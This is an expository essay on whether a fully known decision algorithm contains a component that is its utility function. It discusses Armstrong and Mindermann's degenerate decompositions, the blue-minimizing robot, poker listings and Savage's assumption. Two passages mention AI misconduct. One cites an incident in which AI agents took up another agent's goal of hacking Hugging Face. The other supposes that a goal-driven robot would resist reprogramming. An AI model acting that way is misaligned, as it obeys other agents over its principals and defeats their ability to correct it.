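# Does a fully known decision algorithm contain a component that is its utility function?

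## What it would mean for an algorithm to contain a utility function

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome. An agent with such a function chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Economists and philosophers usually infer an agent's utility function from its choices, without examining how it makes them. When every step of the computation behind those choices is known, we can also ask whether a distinct part of it is the utility function. People disagree about this even for programs of a few lines, because the numbers that determine a choice often combine the system's goals with its beliefs and with shortcuts that save computation.

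Knowing a program's full source code may not tell us which line, if any, contains its utility function. For example, a program might advise its owner whether to take an umbrella. It reads the forecast probability of rain, then prints "take the umbrella" if the probability is above 0.5 and "leave it" otherwise. The rule is clear, but the 0.5 might reflect how much the owner dislikes getting wet or the programmer's opinion of the forecasters, or it might just be a round number that worked well enough.

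*Math for AI safety* (2026), a paper addressed to mathematicians, asks for definitions of goal and belief precise enough to measure both in a system, or to establish that the system has neither. Some people would object that only the system's owner wants anything, which the paper treats as an old reflex. It notes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. It also cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, a goal that came from another AI agent, not a human.

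### Policies, algorithms and utilities

A policy is the full map from situations to actions. The umbrella program's policy is to advise taking the umbrella when the forecast is above 0.5 and leaving it otherwise. A decision algorithm is the step-by-step computation that turns inputs into actions. The umbrella program's algorithm is a single comparison. Another program could implement the same policy with a different algorithm, by looking up each forecast in a long table.

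The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the standard formula for expected utility:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

Here U(o) is the utility of outcome o, P_A(o) is the probability of that outcome given action A, and the sum is over all outcomes. The entry's worked example also concerns an umbrella. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry but carrying the umbrella has 5, staying dry with free hands has 10, and the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella gives a certain utility of 5. Leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is the better choice.

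If the utilities are changed to 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is now better. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore matter as well as their order, but the scale and the zero point do not. If the original utilities are doubled and 3 is added to each, taking the umbrella still beats leaving it, by 13 to 11. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ only in scale and zero point. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare goals to sentences, which have both a form and a meaning. On their account, a value such as 4.3 means nothing by itself, and two utility functions mean the same thing when they represent the same preferences.

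With the original utilities, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility whenever 5 exceeds 10 times the chance of a dry day, which is whenever the chance of rain is above 0.5. A program that stores the numbers 0, 5 and 10 and computes both expected utilities therefore gives the same advice as the one-line program, which contains a threshold instead of a table of utilities.

Real agents seldom maximise anything perfectly, so describing one requires more than a utility function. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) add a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy, with whatever biases the agent has. Reward functions come from reinforcement learning and give a number at each step. In a single choice like this one, the reward function serves as a utility function. A decomposition of a policy is a planner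 and a reward function that together produce that policy.

One decomposition of the umbrella policy combines a fully rational planner with the utilities 0, 5 and 10. Another combines the utilities 2, 4 and 8 with a pessimistic planner that doubles the odds of rain before it calculates. Those utilities favor an umbrella only when the chance of rain is above two in three, and doubling even odds gives exactly two in three. All of the program's advice therefore fits both a level-headed owner and a pessimist who minds the rain less.

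### Three levels of knowledge

In a later post, *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge an observer can have about an agent. An observer with black-box knowledge knows the policy and can predict the agent's output in any circumstances. White-box knowledge also covers the algorithm, including its modules and the connections between them, but without any meaningful names. Structured white-box knowledge adds correct labels, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector", that state what each module does. Armstrong suggests that humans have a mixture of the first and third levels about each other. They watch behaviour and use a theory of mind to supply labels, so they interpret someone who freezes on a stage as afraid.

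Knowing everything about one level may not be enough to determine the next. Different algorithms can have the same policy, as the umbrella programs do, and anyone can add steps to an algorithm without changing its output. Engineers who model a system from its behaviour choose whichever model suits their purpose, and Armstrong thinks that preferring simple models works very well at this stage. Someone with the source code doesn't have this problem, because they can read the algorithm directly.

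Someone who knows the whole algorithm still lacks labels for its parts. The programmer's variable names are unreliable, since a program might compute a table named "utility" and delete it before choosing anything. The connections between parts may not identify them either. In Armstrong's diagram, "beliefs" and "preferences" both feed an action selector, and swapping the two labels leaves the diagram's shape unchanged. The code also doesn't mark where one module stops and another starts. An observer could draw the action selector so large that it includes nearly the whole program, leaving "beliefs" and "preferences" only to pass inputs to it. To exclude such readings, Armstrong adds structural assumptions, which are premises about what beliefs or preferences are like. On his view, someone has to put these in by hand, because observation can provide at most white-box knowledge, which doesn't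 include them.

Without such premises, even knowing everything an agent would ever do rules out no reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and output the policy regardless. They distinguish this ambiguity from the freedom to rescale a reward function, which they consider unproblematic because rescaling preserves the order of preferences. Here the candidates include both a reward function and its exact negative, which reverses that order.

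It is also possible that no part of the code fits the label "preferences". A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that preferences might be a function of the program's parameters that only onlookers compute. If the one-line umbrella program uses the forecast as its probability of rain and maximises expected utility, and if getting wet is the worst outcome and having free hands the best, then its utility function appears nowhere in the program. The threshold of 0.5 still determines that function up to scale and zero point, with carrying the umbrella halfway between the other two outcomes.

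Philosophers draw a similar distinction between being representable by a utility function and having one. Representation theorems prove that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if it maximised expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several critics reply that the same agent also fits quite different descriptions, on which its degrees of belief break the laws of probability and it fails to maximise expected utility. The theorems give no reason to prefer the first description. The philosopher Lyle Zynda suggested looking for facts about an agent's beliefs that don't depend on its preferences and that narrow down the acceptable descriptions. A reader of the agent's source code might hope to find such facts there.

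### What a privileged component would have to satisfy

Here, a "privileged component" is a part of an algorithm that a principled test identifies as the utility function, leaving the observer no free choice. Such a test would have to meet at least three conditions.

First, someone must be able to state the test before seeing which part of the algorithm it selects. An observer who adjusts the test after reading the code will only confirm the opinion he started with. The test must also be able to select nothing, since some programs may contain no utility function.

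Second, the utility function must be unique up to scale and zero point. Two observers who report utilities of 0, 5, 10 and 3, 13, 23 for the same three outcomes agree, because doubling the first set and adding 3 gives the second. An observer who reports 2, 4, 8 disagrees with both, because no change of scale and zero point makes those utilities match theirs.

Some versions of decision theory don't offer even this much uniqueness. In the theory of the mathematician Ethan Bolker and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, the same propositions carry both probabilities and utilities, and different combinations of the two can fit the same preferences. For example, an agent that considers success and failure equally likely, with utilities of 1 and −1, has the same preferences as an agent that considers success three times as likely as failure, with utilities of 1 and −3. Examining the algorithm could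 reveal differences that preferences don't, provided that the algorithm stores probabilities and utilities separately.

A test can hardly identify a unique utility function until someone has also settled which outcomes the function assigns numbers to. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse in a maze is after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Each answer divides the outcomes differently.

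The third condition is that observers who want different things, such as an umbrella seller and a raincoat seller, find the same utility function in the same program. Everyday judgements about people do not meet this standard. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and experiments in which people disagreed about which choice was rational and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. They conclude that the way an observer decomposes a person's policy carries information about the observer. But this evidence is about people judging people, and a formal test on code might avoid the problem.

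These three conditions are not enough, because the rule "the utility is the first table of numbers in the file" meets them all and is arbitrary. A principled test also needs a reason to think that whatever it finds deserves to be called a utility function. Armstrong regards finding such a reason as the challenge.

### The candidate tests

Six tests have some claim to being principled, each starting from something that people ordinarily expect of a utility.

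- Role in the computation: the utility is whatever the algorithm multiplies by probabilities and then compares across actions.
- Response to evidence: beliefs should move when observations come in, while the utility should stay put or, in Armstrong's weaker version, change much more slowly.
- Survival under unlimited computation: the utility is what would still guide choice if the system could calculate without limit and had no more use for shortcuts.
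- Effect of altering the part: a change to the utility should redirect behaviour towards different outcomes and leave the system's knowledge intact, much as, in an experiment that Abel and Ho describe, a rat with a goal stops running to a spot in the maze once the water has gone from it.
- Simplicity of description: the right labels are the ones that give the shortest account of the system.
- Origin in design or training: the utility is the part that a programmer wrote to be the objective, or that a training process shaped to play that role.

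These tests can give different results. The one-line umbrella program fails the first test because no step multiplies a probability by anything, but it may largely pass the last if the programmer chose 0.5 with the owner's dislike of rain in mind.

### Two broad answers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* leaves open to debate what talk of preferences refers to in an agent. On one view, the agent contains a utility function that can be found. June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* is an ambitious proposal of this kind. Ku assumes unlimited computation and a complete causal model of a human brain, and looks for the decision algorithm that the brain implements. The algorithm's steps must correspond to the brain's causal processes, and it must compress the brain's behaviour as well as possible. It must also satisfy charity well, which means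 favouring interpretations that make the agent more coherent and rational.

On the other view, an observer chooses whether to apply the label. Rajcic and Søgaard hold that nobody can measure a system's goal-directedness objectively, from either its behaviour or its internals. They think a measurement shows how well the system fits the framework an observer brings to it. They are open to using such measurements as practical tools so long as researchers state their assumptions.

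Armstrong leaves open how much choice would remain in practice. In his optimistic scenario, a few structural assumptions are enough to divide a human brain into plausible modules. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are so tangled that they cannot be separated even with many examples.

The two views imply different test results. If the utility function is there to be found, tests based on different ideas should consistently identify the same part of a given system. If the label is a choice, they should identify different parts, at least in systems more complicated than an umbrella program, and someone will have to decide which test to believe.

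## Two short programs whose code is known

If a program is only a few lines long, no one can argue that its utility function is somewhere in code nobody has read. Two such programs come up repeatedly in this debate, one that controls an imaginary robot and one that decides a single hand of poker.

### The robot that fires at blue

The robot comes from Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. It carries a camera and a laser on a turret. Written out as code, Alexander's description of its program comes to roughly this:

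```
repeat:
    move forward a fixed distance
    sweep the camera, and for each image:
        if the average blue value > threshold:
            stop
            fire the laser at the matching part of the scene
```

Someone who watched the robot would probably say that it exists to get rid of blue things. Alexander suggests that it might be a surgical robot that destroys cancer cells marked with a blue dye, or a weapon that the US Department of Homeland Security built to fight terrorists in blue uniforms. He then changes the surroundings so that firing at blue no longer reduces the amount of blue.

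First he puts the robot in a room where a gray projector casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot sweeps its camera over the projector without firing, because the projector isn't blue, and then fires through the hologram to no effect. It does the same on every later visit. A machine that aimed to reduce blue would do best to destroy the projector. Next, someone fits a colour-inverting lens over the camera, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot doesn't resist, since no line of its program concerns lenses, and it doesn't correct for the change. From then on it shoots yellow things and leaves blue ones alone.

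Alexander also imagines a side module with human-level intelligence that can watch the robot's behaviour but can't read its code. The module might decide that it is on a mission against blue, learn how hologram projectors work, notice the lens, and feel ashamed of shooting yellow objects. The laser fires as before, because nothing in the loop uses the module's conclusions.

The loop contains only a step length, a threshold, the current image, and an instruction to read the blue channel. It doesn't count blue objects, predict what the laser will do, or compare firing with not firing. It assigns no number to any outcome, and none of its steps could use such a number.

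The best candidate for a goal is the choice of colour channel. Changing "blue" to "red" in the code makes the robot shoot red things, as one would expect from altering a goal. But fitting the lens has a similar effect without changing any code. If the Homeland Security story is true, the word "blue" reflects the designers' belief about their enemies' clothing. If the enemies switched to green uniforms, the designers would edit that word without changing their goal.

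Alexander concludes that the mistake began with the name "blue-minimizing robot". An observer could attribute a more elaborate goal to the robot, such as minimising whatever registers as blue in its present visual field, except holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting, where a curve is bent to pass through every data point and explains none of them. He thinks the goal belonged to the department and was lost when it was translated into code, which left the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

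Some readers thought this proved too much. One argued from control theory, the engineering study of devices such as thermostats. A thermostat on a workbench only opens and closes a switch as its sensor warms and cools, but on the wall of a room it holds the temperature steady, and an engineer will call that its goal. The robot likewise holds the number of blue objects near zero in the surroundings it was designed for. On this view, a hologram shows only that the robot can be defeated, as a thermostat can be by a candle under its sensor. Alexander replied that the program has no variable for the number of blue objects. He added that a robot that truly had the goal of killing terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, because otherwise more terrorists would survive.

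The two agree about what the code contains but disagree about the word "goal". If the control theorist is right, the robot's goal is a fact about how the program and its surroundings interact, and reading the program more closely won't reveal a part that contains the goal.

Armstrong put Alexander's point into notation in a short post of 2017. He separates what an entity does, which is its output, from what it is, which is its algorithm. What it wants is an interpretation that someone constructs from these. Researchers who try to infer preferences often start with an algorithm that already has a slot for them, written al(u). Put a different u in the slot and the same machinery pursues something else. In that case there is a fact about what u is. The robot's algorithm has no slot, so it is just al, with zero variables. An interpreter has to invent both a one-variable algorithm and something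 to put in it, so that

al = alᵢ(uᵢ)

There may be several ways to do this. For the robot, u₁ could give lower numbers to worlds with more blue objects, while al₁ plans on the fixed belief that the laser destroys whatever looks blue. Or u₂ could give one point for every shot at something that registers as blue, while al₂ has no false beliefs. Both pairs reproduce every shot, including the shots through the hologram, and the equation gives no reason to prefer one pair over the other.

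Adding a utility component to the robot doesn't fully settle what its utility function is. In the comments on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Wei Dai described a second robot that behaves like the first but plans ahead. It models the world as a two-dimensional grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. This program has a part that acts as a utility function, but that part scores cells in a grid, and the real world isn't made of coloured cells, so Dai asked what such a robot "actually wants". One reader answered that it wants fewer blue cells according to its current model, and that this rule probably matches no coherent utility function over the real world. Another pointed out that altering the camera would work as well as firing the laser, unless something requires the grid to resemble reality.

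Even so, Dai's robot and Alexander's have the same policy, but only one of them contains a set of utilities. Someone can see this difference by reading the code but not by watching the robots.

### Alice's poker hand

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which reading the code seems to reveal a preference. Alice is playing Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. The shared cards are 7♥, 10♣, 10♠, Q♣ and K♦. Alice holds K♣ and K♥, which give her a full house of three kings and two tens. She can call (match Bob's bet) or fold (give up), and either choice ends the hand.

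Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. Alice can't see 45 of the cards, which make 990 possible pairs, so if Bob's two cards were random, she would win 989 times in 990. But Bob has been playing this hand very confidently.

Alice may want money. Or she may want Bob, and hope to please him by letting him win a large pot. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. Alice calls. Either she wants the money and has judged from the cards that she will win, or she wants Bob and has judged from his manner that she will lose. (The paper's text prints the money reward for both explanations, but the second makes sense only with the other reward.)

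The call doesn't tell us which explanation is right, but the code might. Armstrong and Mindermann give two programs that Alice could be running.

```
Listing 1a
    inputs: Alice_cards, board, Bob_behave
    P_win = card_estimate(Alice_cards, board)
    if P_win > 0.5: call
    else: fold

Listing 1b
    inputs: Alice_cards, board, Bob_behave
    P_win = player_estimate(Bob_behave)
    if P_win < 0.5: call
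    else: fold
```

In the first listing, the cards give a P_win close to 1, and Alice calls. In the second, Bob's confidence gives a low P_win, and she also calls. It seems clear to Armstrong and Mindermann that the first Alice is after money and the second is after Bob. With poor cards against a confident Bob, the first program folds and the second calls, so an observer who saw enough hands could tell which one was running.

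Neither listing has a line that represents money or love. Only the direction of the comparison, combined with the meaning of the number being compared, suggests a preference. To give the program a slot in Armstrong's sense, someone could rewrite the decision as "call if u × (2q − 1) > 0", where q is Alice's estimate of her own chance of winning, and u is 1 if she wants money and −1 if she wants to lose. But to do this for the second listing, they would have to know how its number relates to q.

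As Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, the verdict depends on names such as P_win and player_estimate meaning what they appear to mean. Without the names, the second listing is a function that turns Bob's behaviour into a number p, and a rule to call when p is below 0.5. If p is Alice's chance of winning, she calls when she expects to lose, so she wants to lose. But if p is Bob's chance of winning, she calls when she expects him to lose, so she wants the money. In that case, a confident Bob produces a low p because Alice thinks he is bluffing, which is a common inference in poker.

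The two readings agree on the value of each action as well as on the final decision. Suppose a call wins or loses one unit of money and a fold is worth nothing. On one reading, p is Alice's chance of winning and she wants to lose money. The expected money from a call is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so a call is worth 1 − 2p to her. On the other reading, p is Bob's chance of winning and Alice wants to win money. Her chance of winning is 1 − p, so a call is worth (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p to her. The values are equal for every p because switching readings reverses both the belief and the preference, and the two reversals cancel.

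### Checking what the number tracks

An investigator could next compare p with what happens in the world. Suppose that over a few hundred hands, p is 0.2 whenever Bob looks confident and 0.8 whenever he looks nervous, and that Alice has the better cards in 20% of the confident hands and 80% of the nervous ones. Then p matches Alice's chances exactly but is backwards as a measure of Bob's.

| When Bob looks confident | If p is Alice's chance | If p is Bob's chance |
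|---|---|---|
| Alice's belief | she wins 20% of the time | she wins 80% of the time |
| Actual frequency | 20% | 20% |
| Alice's move | call | call |
| What she wants | to lose | money |

The first reading, that Alice is losing on purpose, assumes that her beliefs are roughly right. Most investigators would choose it, but an Alice who wants money and wrongly thinks that Bob bluffs has the same p, makes the same calls and loses the same pots. Such a mistake is plausible, since poker players often misread one another. Checking what p tracks would settle the matter if we already knew that Alice was accurate, but her accuracy is part of what the investigator is trying to find out.

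A longer program would give the investigator more evidence. If player_estimate learns from experience, the investigator can see what happens after Bob looks confident and then turns over a strong hand. The next time Bob looks confident, the number should be higher if it stands for his chance and lower if it stands for Alice's. Armstrong has suggested a similar test for a variant of this program and described a case in which it would fail. In the word game Codenames, a player must guess which words a teammate has in mind, and Armstrong imagines a player whose model of the teammate gets worse with every correction. If learning can make a model worse, the investigator still can't tell whether the number stands for Bob's chance or Alice's. Armstrong would then look at what else uses the faulty model. If the player uses it whenever she sees or thinks about her teammate, we may reasonably say that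 she is trying to model him and failing.

Surprise is another possible clue. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong treats regret and surprise as signs of a mismatch between what an agent's internal model predicted and what happened. If Alice is astonished when Bob wins, she was expecting to beat him, whatever the variable is called. The second listing has no step that could count as surprise. If a program had such a step, someone would have to identify it, and Armstrong expects people to make such decisions using introspection and their own models of others.

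These checks never make the reversed reading impossible, but each one examines another part of the program, where that reading requires another error. It would be ordinary for Alice to misjudge Bob, but very odd for her also to update her beliefs in the wrong direction after every hand and show astonishment at exactly the results she expected, so an interpreter who applies charity will reject the reversed reading.

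### What a policy leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann's general result about policies also involves reversing two things at once. In their Theorem 1, they show that any reward function fits any policy, and that for any planner that can produce a given policy, some reward function makes it do so. They call both proofs trivial.

They then construct three decompositions that fit any policy whatever, which they call degenerate. Applied to Alexander's robot, these are:

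- An indifferent planner, which runs the robot's program whatever the reward function is, paired with a reward of 0 for everything. The robot wants nothing.
- A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the program would do in each state and 0 for anything else. The robot wants to do exactly what it does, and never makes a mistake.
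- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, paired with a reward of −1 for whatever the program would do and 0 for anything else. The robot hates everything it does, and always does the worst thing available.

The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with both signs reversed, and the same operation works on any decomposition. For a planner F, define −F as the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that (−F)(R) = F(−R). Then (−F)(−R) = F(R), so the reversed pair yields the same policy as the original. So whenever a sensible description of someone fits their behaviour, so does one in which they want the exact opposite and are systematically bad at getting it. The Alice who wants money and reads Bob backwards is a mild example, because her reasoning is sound and the error is in her beliefs.

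All this might seem to call for Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing. Take the simplest decomposition that fits a policy. Running its planner on its reward function gives the policy. A few more instructions wrap that policy in any of the three degenerate pairs. If c is the length of those extra instructions, then

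K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest pair) + c

So the degenerate pairs are always within c of the simplest pair. Reversing both signs also takes only a few instructions, so simplicity can't distinguish a reasonable reward function from its negative.

The size of c depends on the programming language. The result would fail in a language designed so that the sensible decomposition is the single character 0 and every other decomposition is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit the result to languages in which the extra instructions are short. They admit that defining a reasonable language is an open problem, though it is hard to see how a useful language could require long code for a minus sign.

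Armstrong and Mindermann's case that simplicity positively favours the degenerate pairs is weaker, because it also relies on their conjecture that sensible decompositions of human behaviour are longer. Their main evidence is how detailed human biases are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already includes every such purchase, but a sensible decomposition must also separate how much of the price comes from liking chocolate and how much from an irrelevant number, for each good and perhaps each person. They also note that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success, which they take as an indication but not a proof. The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

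Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Counting running time doesn't rule out the greedy pair, because a planner that can read the reward function's code can run the whole program once instead of running it again to score each possible action. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, fails because each degenerate pair has one part that is as simple as possible. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still allow reversed signs and a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

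This is a serious problem for someone who wants to help a person and knows only that person's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, the outcome is at least half as bad as the worst possible case under some reward function that fits the policy.

The theorem, however, is about policies. It assumes an observer who knows what the agent does in every state and how the environment responds, but nothing about the agent's computation. A planner in this sense is only a function from reward functions to policies, so Alexander's robot and Dai's have the same decompositions, although only one of them plans. The theorem therefore can't show that source code leaves preferences undetermined.

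Armstrong makes this point himself in the comments on *Figuring out what Alice wants*. The post answers readers who thought that Alice's behaviour elsewhere would reveal what she wants, such as how she responds to Bob's flirting, what she tells her closest friends, or how she acts after a glimpse of his cards. Armstrong agrees that this would work on a human Alice, but only because we already assume a great deal about how humans behave. An agent could want Bob and yet act in every situation exactly as someone who wanted money would. In the comments, he explains that his own proposal avoids the theorem by looking inside the algorithm, where two agents with the same policy can differ. He would look for the models that people form of situations, and for the judgements of better and worse that they attach to outcomes within those models. This also assumes that such judgements correspond to what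 the person really prefers.

A critic in the same discussion thought that this only moved the problem, because someone still has to say which models in a brain are the person's own. If Alice predicts Bob by running a small copy of him, that copy makes judgements about what is better and worse that aren't hers. The poker program could have the same problem if player_estimate worked by simulating Bob. The code would then contain a preference for Bob to win, which an investigator might mistake for Alice's.

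### Relabelling a known program

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong makes a separate argument about fully known algorithms that doesn't rely on the theorem. He argues that "beliefs" and "preferences" can be swapped on his diagram of an agent without changing any of the arrows.

The second poker listing can illustrate such a swap. Suppose player_estimate's output p measures how much Alice dislikes calling against a man in Bob's mood, and has nothing to do with who will win. She enjoys calling against confident men but not nervous ones, and she doesn't care about the money. The program runs exactly as before, but a number that looked like a probability is now the closest thing it has to a utility. The fact that p lies between 0 and 1 doesn't show that it is a probability, because any bounded set of utilities can be rescaled to fit that range.

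Redrawing the boundaries between modules produces the degenerate pairs again. As Armstrong points out, an action selector that contains nearly the whole program is almost exactly the indifferent planner. If the "preferences" module expands instead, the selector only picks the highest or lowest number, as in the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. These diagrams also tend to be simpler, because they don't have to specify in detail where one module stops and another starts.

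One commenter doubted this last step. Programs made of reusable parts are usually shorter than programs full of copied code, so separating the parts can save more code than it adds. In his example, when hockey teams switch ends for the second period, a description that separates what a team is trying to do from how it plays needs only a small change. Armstrong replied that the division that makes a description shortest is unlikely to be the one that separates preferences from everything else, but he agreed that the question was worth investigating empirically. The hockey argument seems good for systems that keep their skills while their targets change, but it has little force for a poker program of a few lines, which has almost nothing to reuse.

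Swapping labels is also easiest on a bare diagram, which doesn't show what happens inside the boxes. The source code of Dai's robot shows that one part predicts how the grid will look after a shot and another part scores grids. Swapping their labels would mean calling a prediction a preference, which few people would accept because they assume that beliefs make predictions and preferences rank outcomes. These are structural assumptions in Armstrong's sense, but modest ones. Dai's robot has enough structure for them to help tell beliefs from preferences, while the second poker listing does not. Armstrong hopes to add assumptions until only something that is clearly a preference fits the description.

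The commenter's remaining objection was that preferences may be something only onlookers compute, with no counterpart in the program that its programmer would have found useful. Armstrong accepted that preferences are a way of interpreting the robot, just as people use them to interpret each other, but thought they might still prove to be a natural category once someone had defined them. Another commenter saw no special problem here, since any account of what is "really" going on inside a system is a model in some onlooker's head.

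Alexander's robot fits the objection well, since its loop has no part that anyone needs to call a preference. The second poker listing is less clear, because its preference, if it has one, depends on both the "<" sign and what p means. A programmer who changed "<" to ">" would reverse every decision Alice makes, and could describe the edit either as giving her a new aim or as changing her opinion of Bob.

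## An ideal agent that multiplies probabilities by utilities

Alexander's robot and the poker listings have no table of utilities, but the textbook agent of decision theory does. Suppose a program that decides whether to take an umbrella stores one table of probabilities and one of utilities. For each act, it multiplies the probability of each outcome by its utility and adds the products, then picks the act with the largest sum. If any algorithm contains a component that is its utility function, this one should.

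| The 80% program | Rain | Sun | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Umbrella | 10 | 4 | 8.8 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 12 | 2.4 |

The umbrella scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, and going without scores 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 12 = 2.4, so the program recommends taking the umbrella. A second copy of the code with different numbers in its tables computes the same scores.

| The 50% program | Rain | Sun | Score |
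|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Umbrella | 16 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 4.8 | 2.4 |

The 50% program gives rain a lower probability but has larger differences in utility between the rainy outcomes. Changing the scale and zero point can't turn one program's utilities into the other's, because the programs rank two of the outcomes in opposite orders. The 80% program assigns 12 to a sunny day without an umbrella and 10 to a rainy day with one, while the 50% program assigns them 4.8 and 16.

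To make such pairs, choose a positive factor a(s) for each state s, divide the state's probability by it, and multiply the state's utilities by it:

P′(s) = P(s) / a(s)

U′(act, s) = a(s) · U(act, s)

Here the factors are 1.6 for rain and 0.4 for sun. Every product of a probability and a utility stays the same, so the scores do too. If the new probabilities don't add up to 1, dividing them all by their total changes every score in the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same.

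We could also reverse the sign of every utility and have the program pick the smallest sum, or add the same number to both utilities in the rain column, without changing the agent's choices. Similarly, some changes to a reward function leave the best policy unchanged. The factor a(s) matters more here because it shifts weight between the agent's beliefs and its utilities.

### What evidence changes

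Under the response-to-evidence test, observations should change beliefs but not utilities. Suppose both programs read a barometer, and a high reading has a probability of 0.1 before rain and 0.8 before sun. These two numbers are the likelihoods. Bayes's rule multiplies each state's probability by its likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of the products.

After a high reading, the 80% program's probabilities become 1/3 and 2/3, so the umbrella scores 6 and going without scores 8. The 50% program's become 1/9 and 8/9, with scores of 3.2 and about 4.27. Both programs now advise leaving the umbrella at home, and in both the scores stand in the ratio 3 to 4. The same would happen after any other reading, or any series of them, because the likelihood L(s) multiplies products that were already equal:

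P′(s) · L(s) · U′(act, s) = P(s) · L(s) · U(act, s)

So the test identifies the belief table. In each program, one table changes with the barometer and the other doesn't, and an observer could see this even without the variable names. No one could do this with the second poker listing, which had only a single number to interpret. But both programs pass the test even though their utilities differ, so the test can't determine whether a constant factor belongs with the beliefs or with the utilities.

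We could also write a program that stores only the four products, 8 and 0.8 for the umbrella and 0 and 2.4 for going without. After each reading, it multiplies each column by the likelihood and adds up each row. The high reading gives 1.44 for the umbrella and 1.92 for going without, again in the ratio 3 to 4. This program gives the same advice as the other two after every reading. But evidence changes its only table, so by the test it contains no utility function.

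### Savage's assumption

Decision theorists met this problem when they tried to infer beliefs from bets. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts obey certain postulates, those preferences fit expected utility with a single probability function. Savage assumed state-independent utility, which means that a consequence, such as winning $100, has the same utility whichever state it occurs in. This assumption rules out the factor a(s), because multiplying by 1.6 in rain and 0.4 in sun would give the same $100 two different utilities.

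In a letter to Leonard Savage dated 8 January 1971, which the economist Jacques Drèze published in a 1987 book, Robert Aumann sketched a case in which the assumption looks wrong. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) works through four versions. Mrs. Smith needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Her husband is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and she wants his honest opinion of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome. In each version we know what he believes, and the question is whether his bets reveal it.

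In one version, Mr. Smith would be so downhearted if she died that he would enjoy any sum of money half as much. He thinks she has an even chance of surviving. A dollar if she lives is therefore worth twice as much to him as a dollar if she dies, and he bets accordingly. His preferences satisfy all of Savage's postulates, but applying Savage's method to them gives her a two-in-three chance of surviving. If she took that figure to be his opinion, she might agree to the operation because of a belief he doesn't hold.

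If her death would devastate him so much that money would mean nothing to him, he won't bet anything on it, and someone using the method would conclude that he thinks it impossible. His preferences satisfy the postulates in this case too.

In the other two versions, the husband's preferences violate one of Savage's postulates, which serves as a warning. A husband who would become cautious after his wife's death values a sum x at √x if she dies and at x if she lives. When the prize is $100, he would rather bet on a 10% event in which she survives than on her death, which he thinks is 50% likely, since 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10. When the prize is $9, he prefers to bet on her death, since 0.1 × 9 is less than 0.5 × 3. This violates Savage's fourth postulate, which requires his preference between the two bets to stay the same whatever the prize. An ascetic husband, who would find money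 a burden if she died, violates the third postulate instead.

Baccelli concludes that Savage's postulates support only one claim about an agent's beliefs, which is that he must give a probability above zero to any event in which he cares at all about what he gets. Baccelli adds that theorists seldom admit this, and names a 1990 paper by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane as one of the few discussions of the downhearted kind of case. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) argues that letting the numbers depend on the act as well as the state allows still more representations.

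Savage's assumption would determine one pair of tables if we knew which consequences have a constant utility. Suppose the 80% program also handles bets that pay out in tea or ice cream. Its table gives a cup of tea a utility of 5 in any weather, and an ice cream 2.5 in rain and 10 in sun. Multiplying these utilities by 1.6 in rain and 0.4 in sun gives tea 8 in rain and 2 in sun, and ice cream 4 in both. An investigator who offers only tea and assumes its utility is constant will infer an 80% chance of rain. One who offers only ice cream and makes the same assumption about it will infer 50%.

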